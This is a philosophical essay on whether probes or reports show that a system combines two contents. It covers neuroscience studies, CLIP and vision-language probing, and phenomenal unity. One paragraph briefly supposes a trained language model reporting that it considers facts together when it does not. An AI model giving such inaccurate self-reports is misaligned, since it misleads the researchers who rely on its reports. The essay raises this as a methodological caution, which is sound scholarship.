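Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, looked for conjunctive codes in people who didn't need to report a conjunction. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In one experiment, 12 people saw spirals that were red or green and turned clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other, 13 people (four of whom took part in both) saw red or green patterns that were spiky or curvy. In both experiments, their only task was to press a button when the image became 30% brighter or dimmer.

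The spiral experiment largely repeated a study by Seymour and colleagues (2010), who found a conjunctive code for colour and orientation in early visual areas V1 to V4. Taylor and Xu used three analyses, each testing for an interaction term.

The first is the test of generalisation across conditions described earlier. Taylor and Xu trained a linear classifier for orientation on red spirals and checked whether it did worse on green spirals than on new red ones. They also did the reverse, training a classifier for colour on spirals of one orientation and testing it on spirals of the other.

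The second analysis subtracts the response to a red anticlockwise spiral from the response to a red clockwise one, and does the same for green. It then tests whether a classifier can tell the two differences apart. In an additive code the differences are identical except for noise, so the classifier's accuracy stays at 50%. In a conjunctive code they differ by exactly I.

The third is a swap design that separates the stimuli in time instead of space. Some blocks alternated every second between red clockwise and green anticlockwise spirals, and others between red anticlockwise and green clockwise ones. Blood flow responds too slowly to follow the alternation, so the scanner records roughly the sum of the two responses. Both kinds of block give the same sum in an additive code, but in a conjunctive code the sums again differ by I.

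For the spirals, all three analyses gave significant or nearly significant results in V1 and V2 with several different numbers of voxels. V4 produced just one nearly significant result, so Taylor and Xu did not replicate that part of the earlier finding. For the spiky and curvy patterns, no area gave consistent evidence of a conjunctive code. Even for the spirals, no area reached significance when Taylor and Xu reran the third analysis with the earlier study's rule for choosing voxels. They conclude that the brain codes colour and form mostly additively, with a small interactive component in some cases.

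Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, used a different recording method, EEG, and did not find a reliable code for the combination of colour and orientation. They recorded from 16 people who saw 256 striped patterns that varied in orientation, colour, contrast and fineness. They also compared sets of stimuli that contained the same features in different combinations. They could reliably decode four of the six possible pairings, including colour with fineness. They attribute some of the uncertainty to low statistical power, and orientation was hard to decode from the EEG even on its own.

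Nobody asked the observers which colour went with which orientation in the spirals, so the spirals don't show a conjunctive code without the ability to report it. The observers could probably have answered when a single kind of spiral stayed on the screen for 12 seconds. The second experiment may be closer to the opposite case, a report without a conjunctive code. No area had a reliable conjunctive code for colour and spikiness, but the observers could presumably have said that a pattern was red and spiky. However, they saw one pattern at a time, so separate codes for "red" and "spiky" would have been enough for that report.

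### An aftereffect from colours that people could not see

In the McCollough effect, a person looks alternately at, say, orange vertical stripes and blue horizontal ones for several minutes. Afterwards, black-and-white vertical stripes look bluish and horizontal ones look yellowish. Adaptation to colour alone can't explain this, because it would tint both sets of stripes the same way. The visual system must have registered which colour went with which orientation.

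Howard and Webster (*McCollough effect*, 2011) report that Vul and MacLeod (2006) produced the McCollough effect with patterns that alternated at up to 50 Hz, too fast for people to consciously perceive the difference in colour. So the pairing of colour and orientation had a lasting influence on people who could not have reported the pairing.

This is good evidence of a conjunction without access, but weaker evidence of a failure of *joint* access, because the observers could not see the separate colours and so lacked access to one of the two contents. Sperling's observers, by contrast, could report any one row of letters but not the whole card.

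It is also unclear whether the effect requires a conjunctive code in the activations. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* describes the usual reasoning in adaptation experiments, which is that if a mechanism adapts, it must exist. The aftereffect would then reveal neurons tuned to colour and orientation together. But Howard and Webster also describe a model by Horace Barlow that doesn't need such neurons at the start. In this model, channels for colour and orientation come to inhibit each other more strongly when they are active at the same time. The connections between channels then store the pairing, and a probe trained on activity early in adaptation might find only additive codes.

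Later visual processing does use the pairing, since the pairing changes the colours that people see. Howard and Webster describe people with brain damage who can no longer tell which way stripes are oriented but still have good colour vision. After adapting, they can distinguish the stripes by their tint. The aftereffect gives them access to a single feature, colour, which they can report and act on, but not to the pairing that produced it.

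### Pairings that patients cannot report

Damage to both parietal lobes can cause Balint's syndrome, in which people have difficulty seeing more than one object at a time and judging where things are. Wojciulik and Kanwisher (1998) showed a patient with this syndrome two words, one of them coloured. He was at chance at saying which word was coloured, but his reaction times showed that his visual system had paired the colour with the correct word. Another patient, G.K., also showed implicit binding but performed at chance on explicit questions.

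If such a patient can report the words and the colour separately, the case matches code without report more closely than the aftereffect does, because the pairing influences the patient's behaviour but the patient can't use it to answer deliberately. However, reaction times don't show whether the code is conjunctive. Suppose the patient's attention goes to the colour's location, so the word there gets more processing. That word would influence reaction times more, even if the brain had only separate codes for the colour, the word and their locations. Location would then link the word to the colour, as matched tags do in language models.

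Taylor and Xu suggest a similar division between visual and parietal areas. Visual areas represent colour and form on the same spatial maps, which implicitly specifies which colour belongs to which form. The parietal cortex may then have to extract this pairing before a person can consciously perceive it or use it in a task.

Studies of two other patients help separate the possible failures. *The interaction of spatial and object pathways* describes R.M., who made far more binding errors when objects appeared together than when they appeared one after another. He could use timing to bind the features of successive objects, so he did not have a general inability to combine features. The researchers conclude that he seemed to have spatial information that he could not access. *Simultanagnosia* describes K.E., who could name a word but not the colour of its ink. The attribute that K.E. could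 not report still affected performance, which is evidence that K.E.'s brain coded the attribute, but not that it paired the attribute with the word.

### An image model that cannot match its own pairings to a caption

The clearest example of a conjunctive code without a corresponding report comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a single vector, and CLIP scores a match by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

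In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP images of two objects and two captions for each image, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "an orange triangle and a blue square". They also trained linear probes on the image vectors to predict the attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the square, and tested them on combinations of object and attribute absent from the training set.

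| Images | Correct caption chosen (chance is 0.50) | Probe accuracy | Random guessing by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes randomised across positions) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for the probes, because a probe that knew only which two colours were in the picture could choose between them and be right half the time. For a stricter comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise every attribute without linking it to an object. On images, probes on these encoders scored 0.66, far below CLIP's 0.96. On text they scored 0.85, which suggests that much pairing information can survive as incidental mixing even when training doesn't reward keeping it.

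The third set of images is the most useful here. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute is correlated with its position, which gives the probe a shortcut. PUG:SPARE removes this correlation, so, as in the swap design, a linear probe choosing between two attributes can score at most 75% if it relies on additive codes for each position. A score of 95% is therefore good evidence of a conjunctive code.

An invented example shows how CLIP could have this code and still choose captions at random. Suppose the image vector is (1, 1, 0), where the first number records which features are present and the second is 1 for an orange square with a blue triangle and −1 for the swapped scene. The text encoder stores the pairing in its third number instead, so the correct caption is (1, 0, 1) and the swapped one is (1, 0, −1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives both captions a score of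 1. If a linear transformation exchanges the second and third numbers in the text vectors, the scores become 2 and 0.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of CLIP's text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. This substantially improved CLIP's ability to match attributes to objects without changing the encoders. The original vectors therefore already contained information about which attributes belonged to which objects, but CLIP's similarity score did not use it effectively. This is unusually strong evidence that a model can encode such pairings without reporting them, because the similarity score is CLIP's only built-in output and the pairings could not have appeared in another one. But another system that takes CLIP's image vector as input could learn to use them.

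This conclusion is harder to draw about a model that generates its answers in text. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides a suitable method. It trains linear probes at every layer of both the vision encoder and the language model, for example to read the coordinates of the red square in a chart. It classifies a mistake as a perceptual failure if the encoder does not represent the coordinates, and as an extraction failure if the encoder represents them but the language model cannot use them.

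Some wrong answers seem to start with a faulty code. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that vision-language models make more binding errors when the objects in an image share features. The codes the models use to track each object's position were also poorer in such images. The researchers tested whether the poorer codes caused the errors by replacing them with better ones from images with more varied objects. A model with this problem would belong in the cell where both code and report fail.

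*ROLECUE* (2026) tests the contents separately from their combination, using only the model's answers. The model has to say whether the colour of the agent in a picture (the one performing the action) matches the colour in a sentence. The researchers also ask for each colour separately and compare the two answers outside the model. If both are correct but the model's joint answer is wrong, they count a "component-joint disagreement". This is close to a direct behavioural test for a lack of joint access. It doesn't show whether the model has a conjunctive code, because the successful comparison takes place outside the model, as it did with the two unconnected networks.

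### Correct reports without a code at the probed site

A system that reports a conjunction correctly must combine the contents somewhere, but a probe can miss where or how it does so.

A probe can miss a conjunctive code because the experimenter chose the wrong layer. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a task in which a model must track the colours of shapes. In vision-language models, the colour first became readable at the shape word in the original description, and only in later layers at the shape word in a further set of associations. A probe at the second word would find no pairing of colour and shape before those later layers. A code can also fade in later layers, as the interaction between truth and negation did in Llama.

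The same study illustrates the risk of probing the wrong position. Text-only versions of the models had little readable colour information at either word. More detailed tracing of the computation in smaller models showed that the text-only versions linked shapes and colours by position. An experimenter who probed only the shape words might wrongly conclude that these models could not pair shapes with colours.

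Averaging over positions can hide a pairing just as thoroughly. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* compared ways of reading the same image encoder, SigLIP, which uses 729 patches per picture. For each picture, the researchers made edited versions in which the target object exchanged its colour, shape or both with another object. A probe had to classify both the original and the edited picture correctly, which random guesses would do 2.8% of the time:

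| What the probe reads | Coloured shapes among distractors | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's own summary vector | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Patches selected by learned attention | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Patches known to contain the target | 99.3% | 33.0% |

The test on photographs was slightly different, because the probe had to answer two questions about the colours of different objects of the same kind, such as two animals. Guessing would get both answers right 1% of the time, and a probe that saw only the questions did so 2.3% of the time. The best score was low partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

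The average does badly for two reasons. If an edit affects only four of the 729 patches, it moves the average by about half a percent of the change at those patches. Swapping features also leaves the picture with the same colours and shapes overall, so if the patches code them additively, the changes cancel. When the target appeared alone, every method was at least 99.6% accurate, so an experimenter who tested only the summary vector might have concluded that the encoder could represent colours and shapes but not their combinations.

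A probe may also miss a conjunctive code because of the code's format. Huang and colleagues argue that linear probes are not enough for binding, because separating every combination linearly may require an enormous number of dimensions. A nonlinear probe avoids this problem but may combine the contents itself.

Finally, a system may retrieve the objects one at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL single letters in four colours and measured how similar its codes were for each combination of colour and letter. A red T is somewhat similar to a red L and a green T in an ideal additive code, but no more similar to them than to any other combination in an ideal conjunctive code. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the additive pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

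A perfectly additive code could produce the second figure, so it does not show that the code was partly conjunctive. With four colours and four letters, the ideal additive and conjunctive patterns correlate at 0.63, if sharing one feature counts as half similarity and the comparison includes each combination's similarity to itself.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained the model to search for a target, such as a grey F, in scenes with 50 objects. One version learned to answer directly. The other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both were nearly perfect on scenes with one target, like those in training, but only the version that listed the objects also did well on scenes with several targets. The extra targets should have made the task easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut.

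In Molmo, another model trained to point to objects, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. When a model attends to one object at a time, it can get the colour and the shape from separate codes, since both belong to that object. Once it has written "grey" and "F" together, it can also get the pairing from its own text. A probe applied before this process might find no code for the conjunction that the model later reports. The similarity measurements used single-object scenes and Qwen2.5-VL before its pointing training, so they don't show what code the trained version used in crowded scenes.

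### What each outcome allows a tester to say

When the probe finds a conjunctive code and the system also reports the conjunction correctly, the tester can say that the system has joint access to the contents, at least for report, and that the probed layer combines them. The report is enough to support the first claim. To show that the report depends on the code, the tester needs to intervene, for example by reversing the interaction term.

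If a system reliably reports a conjunction but the probe finds no code for it, the system still has joint access, because the conjunction is available for report. The negative result applies only to the layer, position and type of probe tested. If the system wrote out intermediate steps, the tester should say so, because the system may be unable to report the conjunction without them.

If a probe finds a conjunctive code but the system doesn't report the conjunction, the tester can say that the system combined the contents but did not express the combination in its answer. If the system can report each content alone in the same format, the tester can also say that the conjunction was unavailable for that report. It may still be available for reasoning or for another kind of response, so the tester should check both before concluding that the system lacks joint access.

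Finding neither a conjunctive code nor a report of the conjunction is evidence against joint access only if both tests could have detected it. The tester can check this by running the probe and asking the question on a similar system trained to combine the same two contents. If both tests succeed there, their failure on the original system is much more convincing.

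## Interpreting a result: joint access, or a layer that mixes its inputs

Researchers can agree on the measurements and still disagree about what a positive probe result shows. Some may consider probing a more direct test of joint access than a system's report, because it examines the system's internal state instead of its behaviour. Others may reply that a positive result shows only that a layer mixes its inputs. Much of the disagreement is about what makes a conjunction available to a system.

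### Why a probe might be more direct than a report

Joint access is about what a system could do with the information available to it. Each report is a single use of that information, so even a long series of reports is only a sample of the possible uses. With a probe, an experimenter can examine the state that would make those uses possible, across thousands of inputs, without asking the system anything.

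Reports can also fail at the output stage. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Tim Bayne describes three patients with blindsight, whose brain damage leaves them unaware of anything in part of their visual field. They had to signal when a light flashed there. After practice they did well when they blinked or pressed a key, but they were at chance when they responded by saying "yes". In another study, people without brain damage had to respond to a light in all three ways at once. On a single trial they might press the button but not say "yes", often without noticing the inconsistency. These studies involved single contents, but a conjunction could presumably also fail to reach speech.

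The way an experimenter asks a question can change what is available to the subject. Bayne describes five patients who neglected the left side of space. They compared two drawings of an animal, one with its left half replaced by that of a different animal. All five judged the drawings to be identical, but three noticed the odd one when asked which drawing better fitted the animal's name. These three may have been aware of the difference all along, or the second question may have made them aware of it. A language model's activations at a sentence can't depend on a question that comes later, so a probe trained on those activations avoids this problem.

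Training is another reason to distrust reports. A language model rewarded for reporting that it considers all the facts together might report this even if it doesn't. This is a serious problem for reports about the system's own state, which Bayne calls introspective reports. But the usual behavioural test of joint access uses reports about the world, such as which shelf a cup belongs on. If the experimenter has balanced the questions, the model can't reliably answer them without combining the owner and the colour. In this test, training is a better reason to doubt a failure than a correct answer, because a model trained not to identify people in photographs, for example, might have the conjunction of a face and a name but not report it.

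### A decoder outside the system

Activations show what is available to a system only if we know what the rest of the system can do with them. Similarly, an engineer can often tell that a glass is fragile without dropping it, but only by knowing how that kind of glass responds to impacts. A probe is outside the system, so it is not one of the consumers that the definition of joint access concerns.

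Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, raise this objection to research on brain activity. They reject the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Under the dictum, a linear classifier stands in for the brain's readout. A single neuron can compute something like a weighted sum, so the brain could presumably read whatever a linear classifier can. But Ritchie and colleagues argue that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", because they use any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

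Higher decoding accuracy doesn't always identify the brain area that specialises in a feature. For example, most cells in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet a brain-imaging study found that classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Failed decoding can also mislead. Recordings from single neurons show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode it from fMRI scans of the same areas.

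A defender of probing can reply that much of this trouble comes from the scanner. Each fMRI measurement pools the activity of many neurons, and a classifier may exploit quirks in how the scanner samples them. No part of the brain receives those pooled measurements, but a language model's next layer does receive the activations that a probe reads. If a linear probe can read an XOR from them, a single unit in that layer could do so in one step.

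This reply deals with the measurement problem, but not with the fact that classifiers use any information that helps predict the label. The experimenter fits the probe's weights to a chosen label, while the next layer's weights are already fixed. The system also may not use the contents that the probe decodes. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, which was possible because each decimal number corresponds to a binary one.

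A layer can pass the XOR test without combining two features. Suppose a layer has four units, one for each of the numbers 0 to 3, and only the unit for the current number is on. In binary these numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Linear probes can read the first digit by adding the units for 2 and 3, the second by adding the units for 1 and 3, and their XOR by adding the units for 1 and 2. All three probes are perfectly accurate, and the layer has an interaction term, but it has not combined the two digits, because the network never represented them separately.

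Even when a network starts with two separate contents, a single unit that receives both inputs is enough for it to pass the test, as the ReLU example showed. If passing were sufficient for joint access, a layer of random units could give a system joint access to many pairs of contents that no part of the system could use together.

Joint access requires only that the conjunction be available, but it must be available to the system as it is. A code that one unit could read in a single step meets this requirement if the model could read it when a prompt called for it, but not if reading it would take further training or an added part.

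Language models complicate this because a prompt can give them a new task without changing their weights. A code that a model has never used may therefore still be available to it. An experimenter can test this by adding various rules after the sentence, as in the shelf task, and checking whether the model can follow them. The evidence of availability then comes from the model's answers, not from the probe.

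A correct report shows that the model has joint access to two contents, at least for report, and a successful probe does not. Reports are therefore the more direct test of whether the system can use the combination. But they are poor evidence of where or when the model combined the contents, since it may have done so only because of the question. A probe tests more directly whether a particular layer has combined them.

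Linking the probe to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues think a simple link is not enough. They describe a study in which researchers could decode the category of a shape from both early visual areas and a later area involved in recognising objects. The decoding differed between correct and incorrect trials only in the later area. This is some evidence that the brain uses the information in that area. But a region can carry information that correlates with what guides behaviour, yet is in a format the brain can't use directly.

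Ritchie and colleagues would prefer the activations' structure to predict behaviour in more detail. In two studies they cite, people categorised an object faster when the pattern of brain activity lay further from a classifier's boundary. An experimenter could check whether a model is more confident about the shelf when the XOR probe's total is further from its threshold. This would be weaker evidence than reversing the interaction term, because a clearly worded sentence might both strengthen the code and make the model more confident.

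### How many consumers must the code reach?

An intermediate view is that a conjunctive code is weak evidence of joint access on its own, but becomes stronger evidence as experimenters show that it drives report, reasoning and choice. Bayne takes a similar view of single contents. The more widely available a content is, the more comfortable he is attributing it to the agent rather than just to one of its components. He is less confident about contents that drive only a few responses, as in the blindsight patients who could respond by blinking but not by saying "yes".

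A conjunctive code that affects only a single output isn't enough for joint access. In some hallways with a switch at each end, the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The current through the bulb is then a conjunctive code for the positions of the two switches, and it is causally effective, since interrupting it turns off the light. But we wouldn't say that the house has joint access to the two positions, because the circuit can use their XOR only to control the light.

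A more complex system could contain a circuit like this. Imagine two robots, each of which brakes when exactly one of its two front sensors detects an obstacle. An experimenter reverses the interaction term in the layer that controls the brakes and checks three kinds of behaviour. The results might be as follows:

| Behaviour | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Reversed | Reversed |
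| Saying whether the sensors disagree | At chance before and after | Correct before, reversed after |
| Inferring that a sensor may be faulty if they disagree | At chance before and after | Correct before, reversed after |

The first robot has a fixed-purpose circuit that uses the XOR to brake, but the robot can't report the XOR or reason from it. In the second robot, the same code guides braking, reporting and reasoning, which is good evidence of joint access. An experimenter who looked only at braking could not tell the robots apart.

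Different outputs don't always involve different consumers. Bayne points out that one consuming system can act through speech, button presses or eye movements, and that similar movements can come from different systems. For example, some patients can grasp an affected limb but can't point to it to show where the damage is, while others can point but not grasp. A language model that gives the shelf as a word, a number and a line of code may be using the same consumer three times. A more informative test would have the model state the conjunction, infer something new from it, and choose an action that depends on it. Even then, the experimenter would have to trace the computation to learn whether these tasks use separate consumers.

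The view also has to allow for systems that can't report anything. Bayne discusses monkeys that pressed bars to indicate which of two competing images they saw. He doubts that the presses were reports but counts them as good evidence of experience because they were intentional actions. An animal or a robot without language might also have joint access for reasoning and choice.

It is not obvious how many consumers two contents must share to count as jointly accessible. Bayne imagines a creature with five consuming systems, where one content is available to the first four and another to the last four. The two contents share three consumers, so he calls them partially access-unified. He expects partial failures of access unity to be more common than complete ones because the control of behaviour is so complicated. In such cases, naming the consumers that have access to the conjunction is more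 informative than answering yes or no.

If the intermediate view is right, most of the evidence for joint access comes from interventions and behaviour, and the probe is mainly useful for finding where to intervene, so it can't replace reports, which are part of the evidence. But probing and editing together can show that a system uses one code for several tasks, which reports alone can't show. Joint access doesn't require such a shared code, because a system could combine the two contents separately for each task. If the first robot's answers had been correct both before and after the edit, it would have had joint access by some route other than its braking circuit.

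### Separate instances of one model

Many people can talk to the same language model at once. *Where is the Mind?* uses the term *virtual instance* for the model as it runs in one conversation, and notes that a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. Suppose one user tells one instance that a cup belongs to Alice, and another user tells a second instance that the cup is red. Each instance has been told only one of these facts, although it might seem that the model now has both.

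The instances share weights, but the weights stay fixed while the model runs, so they hold no information about either conversation. That information is in the activations, which each instance computes separately. This is true even when the instances run on the same chip. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that serving software processes requests in batches, adding one token to each request at every step. The paper also proposes a way to answer several questions about one document in parallel. The stored vectors for the different answers sit in the same row of memory. For each answer, the chip scans all of them but masks out those for the other answers, so each answer depends only on the document and its own question.

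If an experimenter joins the activations of the two instances, the result is additive by construction, as it was for the two unconnected networks. A linear probe would therefore fail to read the XOR because of the architecture, and running the experiment would mainly test whether the software works.

Separate instances of a transformer may share some activations. The model stores key and value vectors for earlier tokens and uses them in attention when it processes later ones. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a service may reuse these vectors when another request has a matching prompt. Two instances that begin with the same document might therefore use the same stored vectors, including any conjunctive code for two facts in the document. Each instance would then have both facts because both were in its own prompt, and whatever the users add afterwards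 would stay separate.

Two instances with the same weights can look more connected than they are. A probe trained on one should work on the other, and adding the same vector to both should change their behaviour in similar ways. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) makes a related point about personality traits. Researchers may be able to control a model's sycophancy with a direction in its activations, but that doesn't show they have found the boundaries of a single AI mind. Similarly, finding the same conjunctive code in two instances doesn't show that either has access to what the other was told.

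Instances can pass information to each other as text. Suppose the first instance writes "The cup belongs to Alice" and a program adds this sentence to the second instance's conversation. The second instance computes its own activations for the sentence. A linear probe may now be able to read the XOR of owner and colour from the second instance, but the first instance still has no information about the colour.

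To confirm that the conjunctive code arises in the receiver, an experimenter can save the message and add it to the conversation after the first instance has stopped running. The receiver's activations should be the same as if the first instance were still running, apart from small rounding differences. The two instances together therefore have no joint access beyond what the receiver has alone.

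The receiver also gets only what it can infer from the message. *Where is the Mind?* discusses a model that planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it began writing the line. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit".

Yandex Research's *The KV cache as an agent runtime* describes a closer connection between instances, called Hogwild! Inference, in which several instances of a model write to a shared attention memory and can read each other's partial work immediately. One instance's activations can depend on what another is still writing. A linear probe could therefore find an interaction between a content from one instance and a content from the other, so a negative result would be informative. Any interaction would still arise in an instance that reads the other's work. If each reads the other's,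 both might have joint access.

A lack of joint access between separate instances doesn't settle whether they belong to one mind. *This Is So Claude!* discusses a "model-persona" view, on which the candidate mind includes every stretch of conversation, in any instance, where the same model has the same persona. On this view, two instances could be parts of one mind without joint access to what each has been told. Someone who thinks a mind must have joint access to all its contents will reject this view, but if Bayne and Chalmers are right about Sperling's experiment, human minds don't meet that requirement either.

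### From joint access to joint experience

Even conclusive evidence of joint access would not establish whether a system has phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers distinguish two versions of the binding problem: how a system brings separate pieces of information together so that they can jointly control behaviour, and why the system experiences them as belonging together. Probes and interventions address only the first, and even a complete solution to it could leave unexplained why the system experiences the information at all.

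A lack of joint access doesn't settle whether two contents are experienced together either. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) discusses a split-brain patient who saw "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient said "ring" but picked out a key with the left hand, although a keyring was also available. As in the TAXABLE example, each response reflected only one of the words. On Bayne and Chalmers's view, the patient might still have experienced both words together.

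Lövgren argues that a different explanation is better. When people can report a content, reason from it and act on it, the best explanation is usually that they experience it. So when a patient can use two contents separately but not together, Lövgren thinks the best explanation is that the patient does not experience them together. This conclusion applies only if the patient is a single subject, since two subjects in one brain would each have their own experiences.

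Blindsight patients can answer questions about things they say they don't see, but Lövgren argues that this does not break the link between use and experience, because the information is not available to them in the full sense. When asked, one thirsty patient could say where an object was, but did not reach for it even though it was a glass of water. This case supports the requirement that a content be available for several purposes, not just for answering a question.

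Even if the argument works for people, it is hard to apply to artificial systems, because it relies on a link between access and experience that we know from human beings, and we have no comparable evidence for language models. Bayne defends the more cautious principle that, other things being equal, phenomenally unified experiences will be available to the same consuming systems. To use this principle to argue for disunity, one must first show that the system has both experiences, which a probe can't do. Bayne adds that if two states share no consumers, we may have reason to doubt that they are conscious at all, as well as that they are unified.

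### Partial access in an artificial workspace

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that conscious AI systems, if they are possible, may not have unified or determinate experiences. He begins with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a wide range of processes. The standard version of the theory has one workspace, and information either enters it fully or not at all.

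Schwitzgebel sees no compelling reason to build an artificial system this way. A robot might broadcast information about movement to one area and information about speech to another, with few connections between them. Several subsystems might each have access to a different part of a shared workspace. He calls the possible result "a patchwork of partial availabilities". Some information might also be only partly broadcast, making it indeterminate whether the system was conscious of it.

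Two experiences might then each be unified with a third but not with each other. Schwitzgebel imagines sitting on a damp park bench, looking at the trees and remembering when they were smaller. In a partly connected system, the feeling of damp might be unified with both the sight of the trees and the memory, while the sight and the memory are not unified with each other. If access can have the same structure, a tester who finds joint access to P and Q, and to Q and R, can't infer joint access to P and R. Each pair needs its own test, so ten contents require 45 tests.

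Schwitzgebel's argument about experience doesn't depend entirely on global workspace theory. He thinks most other theories of consciousness also allow disunity and indeterminacy. He makes an exception for integrated information theory, whose axioms rule them out. He also suggests that human experience may be less unified than it seems, because introspection and memory may impose unity on it.

Bayne and Chalmers would resist the idea of partly unified experience. They find it difficult or impossible to imagine a subject who has two experiences at once without experiencing them together, and they take this as some evidence that it can't happen. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, reject this kind of evidence. There may be no one determinate thing it is like to be such a subject, so trying to imagine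 it may be self-contradictory. Even if the task is coherent, failing at it may show little, just as our inability to imagine what echolocation is like for a bat doesn't show that bats lack such experiences.

The dispute affects how we interpret partial joint access. Bayne doubts that phenomenal unity comes in degrees, and thinks that even if it does, we have no reason to assume that its degrees match those of access. A tester might find that a system can use two contents together in inference but not in speech. This result would be about the system's access, and would be compatible with the system having fully unified experiences or none at all.
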